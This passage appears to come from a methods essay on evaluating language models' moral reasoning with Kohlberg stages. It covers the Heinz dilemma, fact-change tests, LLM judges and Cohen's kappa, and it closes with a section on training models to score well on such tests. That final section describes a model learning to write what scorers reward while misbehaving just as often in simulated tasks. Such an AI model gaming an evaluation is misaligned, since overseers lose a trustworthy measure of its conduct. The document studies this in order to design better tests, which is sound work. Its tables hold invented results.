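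> Heinz should take the drug. His wife's life matters more than the druggist's profit, because a person must be alive to use property or any other right. The social contract supports this conclusion. Property law is important too, since people could not trade or plan ahead if anyone could take what they needed, so Heinz should leave the money he has and accept his punishment. A loving husband would not let his wife die.

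Before collecting answers, the researchers write criteria for each stage, with examples and rules for difficult cases. They then separate each answer into judgments and match each judgment to the closest criterion, as in Standard Issue Scoring.

| Part of the answer | Matching criterion | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Life matters more than profit, because other rights depend on it | Life has priority as the basis of other rights | 5 |
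| The social contract supports this | None, because it gives no reason | Not scored |
| People could not trade or plan if anyone could take things | Property law makes an orderly society possible | 4 |
| A loving husband would not let his wife die | A good husband cares for his wife | 3 |

The verdict that Heinz should take the drug goes in a separate column and does not affect the stage. So-Moral also scores "Would you do this?" and "Why?" separately. By contrast, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) scored people's predictions of an answer to a moral question on a single scale, where a prediction with the right reasons but the wrong verdict would get only one point out of five. Such a scale would confuse content with structure in a test of moral reasoning, though it may suit a test of prediction.

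The sample answer is at Stage 5 if the scorer counts the highest reason, and at Stage 4 if the scorer averages the three reasons. Deleting the remark about a loving husband would raise the average to 4.5, even though the rest of the argument would be the same. Neither method identifies the reason that matters most to the verdict.

The researchers can ask the model to name that reason. They can also copy the conversation 20 times and ask the question in each copy, which no interviewer can do with a person. If 14 copies name the argument about rights and six name the one about a loving husband, the result is 70 percent Stage 5 and 30 percent Stage 3. The model may be wrong about what influenced it, so its answer shows which reason it endorses but not necessarily what caused its verdict.

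Length and wording need separate controls. As in the matched experiment, the researchers can compare answers with and without a word limit, here about 80 words. *Time Machine Experiments* similarly capped answers at the length of the reference answer plus five words. Its scoring rules also prohibited counting fluency or vocabulary for or against an answer.

Such an instruction may not be enough, so the researchers should test judges with the same kind of style swap used for DIT items. For example, they could rewrite the last reason as "spousal devotion imposes an inviolable imperative that precludes acquiescence in her demise." This is still a Stage 3 appeal to being a good husband, so a judge that moves it to Stage 5 is scoring the vocabulary.

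Next, the researchers change one relevant fact. In the new version, the druggist has only one dose and needs it for his own dying daughter. The argument that life matters more than profit no longer settles the question, because there is a life on each side. In another version, they change only the day on which Heinz breaks in. Each version goes to the model 20 times in new conversations, with these invented results:

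| Version | Model A says to take the drug | Model B says to take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different day | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Druggist's daughter needs the dose | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Model A's verdicts follow the reason it gave. Model B's do not, but the researchers should read its new reasons before concluding that it ignored the change. An answer that still discusses the druggist's profit clearly overlooks the new fact, but one that argues Heinz's wife is more likely to survive may not. The researchers also need to agree in advance on which facts are relevant, since their own moral views could otherwise influence the result.

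Another test checks whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer can affect the verdict. The MoReBench team replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and the models changed their choices 81 to 92 percent of the time. When the expert argued for the action the model had already favored, at most about 10 percent of choices changed. Written reasoning can therefore change a verdict, but these models may simply have followed whatever argument they were given.

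Finally, the researchers probe the answer as an interviewer would. They might ask, "Why does the social contract support this?" The reply may contain a reason they can score, but the question also signals that the remark needs a better defense. The researchers should ask every model the same neutral questions and separately report scores from before and after probing.

### Checking the judges

The scoring should include at least three LLM judges from different developers, none judging its own answers. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) followed this rule with 20 models, each of which reviewed the reasoning of the other 19. The judges agreed with a kappa of 0.67. But judges can agree because they share a bias. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models deciding whether texts contained moralizing language agreed with each other about as well as people did. The models found moralizing language in 59 percent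 of the texts, compared with 49 percent according to the corpus's own labels. Asking the models for explanations increased their agreement without making them more accurate overall.

Human coders therefore need to score a sample independently, without knowing which model wrote an answer or what the judges decided. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), for example, two annotators used the judge's rubric, scored each quality separately, and did not know which model had written a response. The sample covered the full range of the judge's scores. Sampling this way helps when low-stage answers are rare, although the wider spread of scores can inflate agreement.

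Suppose a coder and a judge each score 100 reasons:

| | Judge: Stage 5 | Judge: lower stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder: Stage 5 | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Coder: lower stage | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 reasons. But two scorers who assigned stages at random, in the same proportions, would both choose Stage 5 for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the reasons and a lower stage for 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent. Chance alone would thus produce 74 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the scorers filled:

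kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge marking answers as correct or incorrect agreed with one human rater 86 percent of the time, only slightly more often than in this example. Its kappa was higher, at 0.73, because correct and incorrect answers were more evenly balanced.

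Some researchers adjust kappa for lopsided categories. *The Moralization Corpus* uses one such measure, which for two categories is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Here it would be 0.64, much higher than kappa, even though the judge recognized only six of the 20 reasons that the coder put at a lower stage. If most model answers are at Stage 5, the main purpose of the check is to find the exceptions, so the full table is more informative than either number. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 reasons, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6. With 500, it would extend about 0.13 on either side of the estimate.

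Stages are ordered, so a disagreement between Stages 2 and 5 is worse than one between Stages 4 and 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account. Where coders disagree, they can write additional rules and test them on new answers. *Time Machine Experiments* raised exact agreement on disputed cases to 73 percent with six such rules.

Averages can hide large differences, so the final report should give the percentage of reasons at each stage and the percentage that no one could score, separately for each dilemma and wording. Stage labels can make small differences look large. In the ranges that *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* gives for Gibbs's short form, a score of 325 counts as Stage 3, but 326 counts as a transition toward Stage 4.

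### Stages or rubrics

Researchers can use stages to compare models with people who have taken similar tests since the 1950s. They can also measure a format gap, because the same scale can apply to a reason someone chose and a reason someone wrote. But stages rank types of justification in a disputed order, and they show little about whether an answer addresses the important facts. An answer could leave out Alex's altitude sickness and still include a Stage 5 argument about the value of medical research.

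A rubric would catch that omission. It can also give credit for care, loyalty or practical judgment without ranking them by stage. Snoswell and colleagues likewise favor evaluating the quality and consistency of reasoning over checking verdicts. However, rubrics also contain moral assumptions. The Himalayan rubric treats it as a serious fault to claim that one option is universally correct, which some moral philosophers would dispute. More than four-fifths of the experts who wrote MoReBench's rubrics came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Each dilemma also has its own criteria, so a score of 70 on one is not equivalent to a 70 on another.

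Stages are the better choice for measuring the format gap, provided that researchers use them only to classify justifications. A rubric combined with changes of fact would be more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job. Researchers can apply both methods to the same answers with little extra work, since they have already divided the answers into separate judgments. They could then see which method's scores better predict what the model does in simulated tasks. No one has yet shown that either method's scores predict this behavior.

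### Training for the test

Developers can train a model to do well on any scoring scheme they can read. A rubric is especially convenient for this because it already assigns points to desirable features. MoReBench cites work by Gunjal and colleagues that uses rubrics as rewards in training. A published stage manual could be used the same way, with a judge rewarding the model whenever its answer matches a Stage 5 example.

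Keeping the test secret helps only partly. The MoReBench team made 500 dilemmas public and reserved the other 500 for private testing. A model can't memorize the private criteria, but it can still learn what such criteria usually reward, such as naming everyone affected and acknowledging uncertainty. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Zhu and Lazar could examine the wording of the criteria because half of them were public.

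A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring rules and old dilemmas but write new dilemmas for each round of testing. Changes of fact are harder to train for than vocabulary, because the model has to work out what a new fact means for the case. A developer could still train for them, but training that made the model respond correctly to relevant facts in unfamiliar dilemmas would teach some of what the test is meant to measure. If the training worked only on dilemmas like the training examples, new kinds of dilemma should reveal that.

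A model that responds well to new facts in writing may still behave differently when it has a task to complete, so researchers should compare its scores with its conduct again after each major change in training. If a new version's average rises from Stage 4 to Stage 5, but it responds no better to changes of fact and misbehaves just as often in simulated tasks, it has most likely learned to write what the scorers reward.
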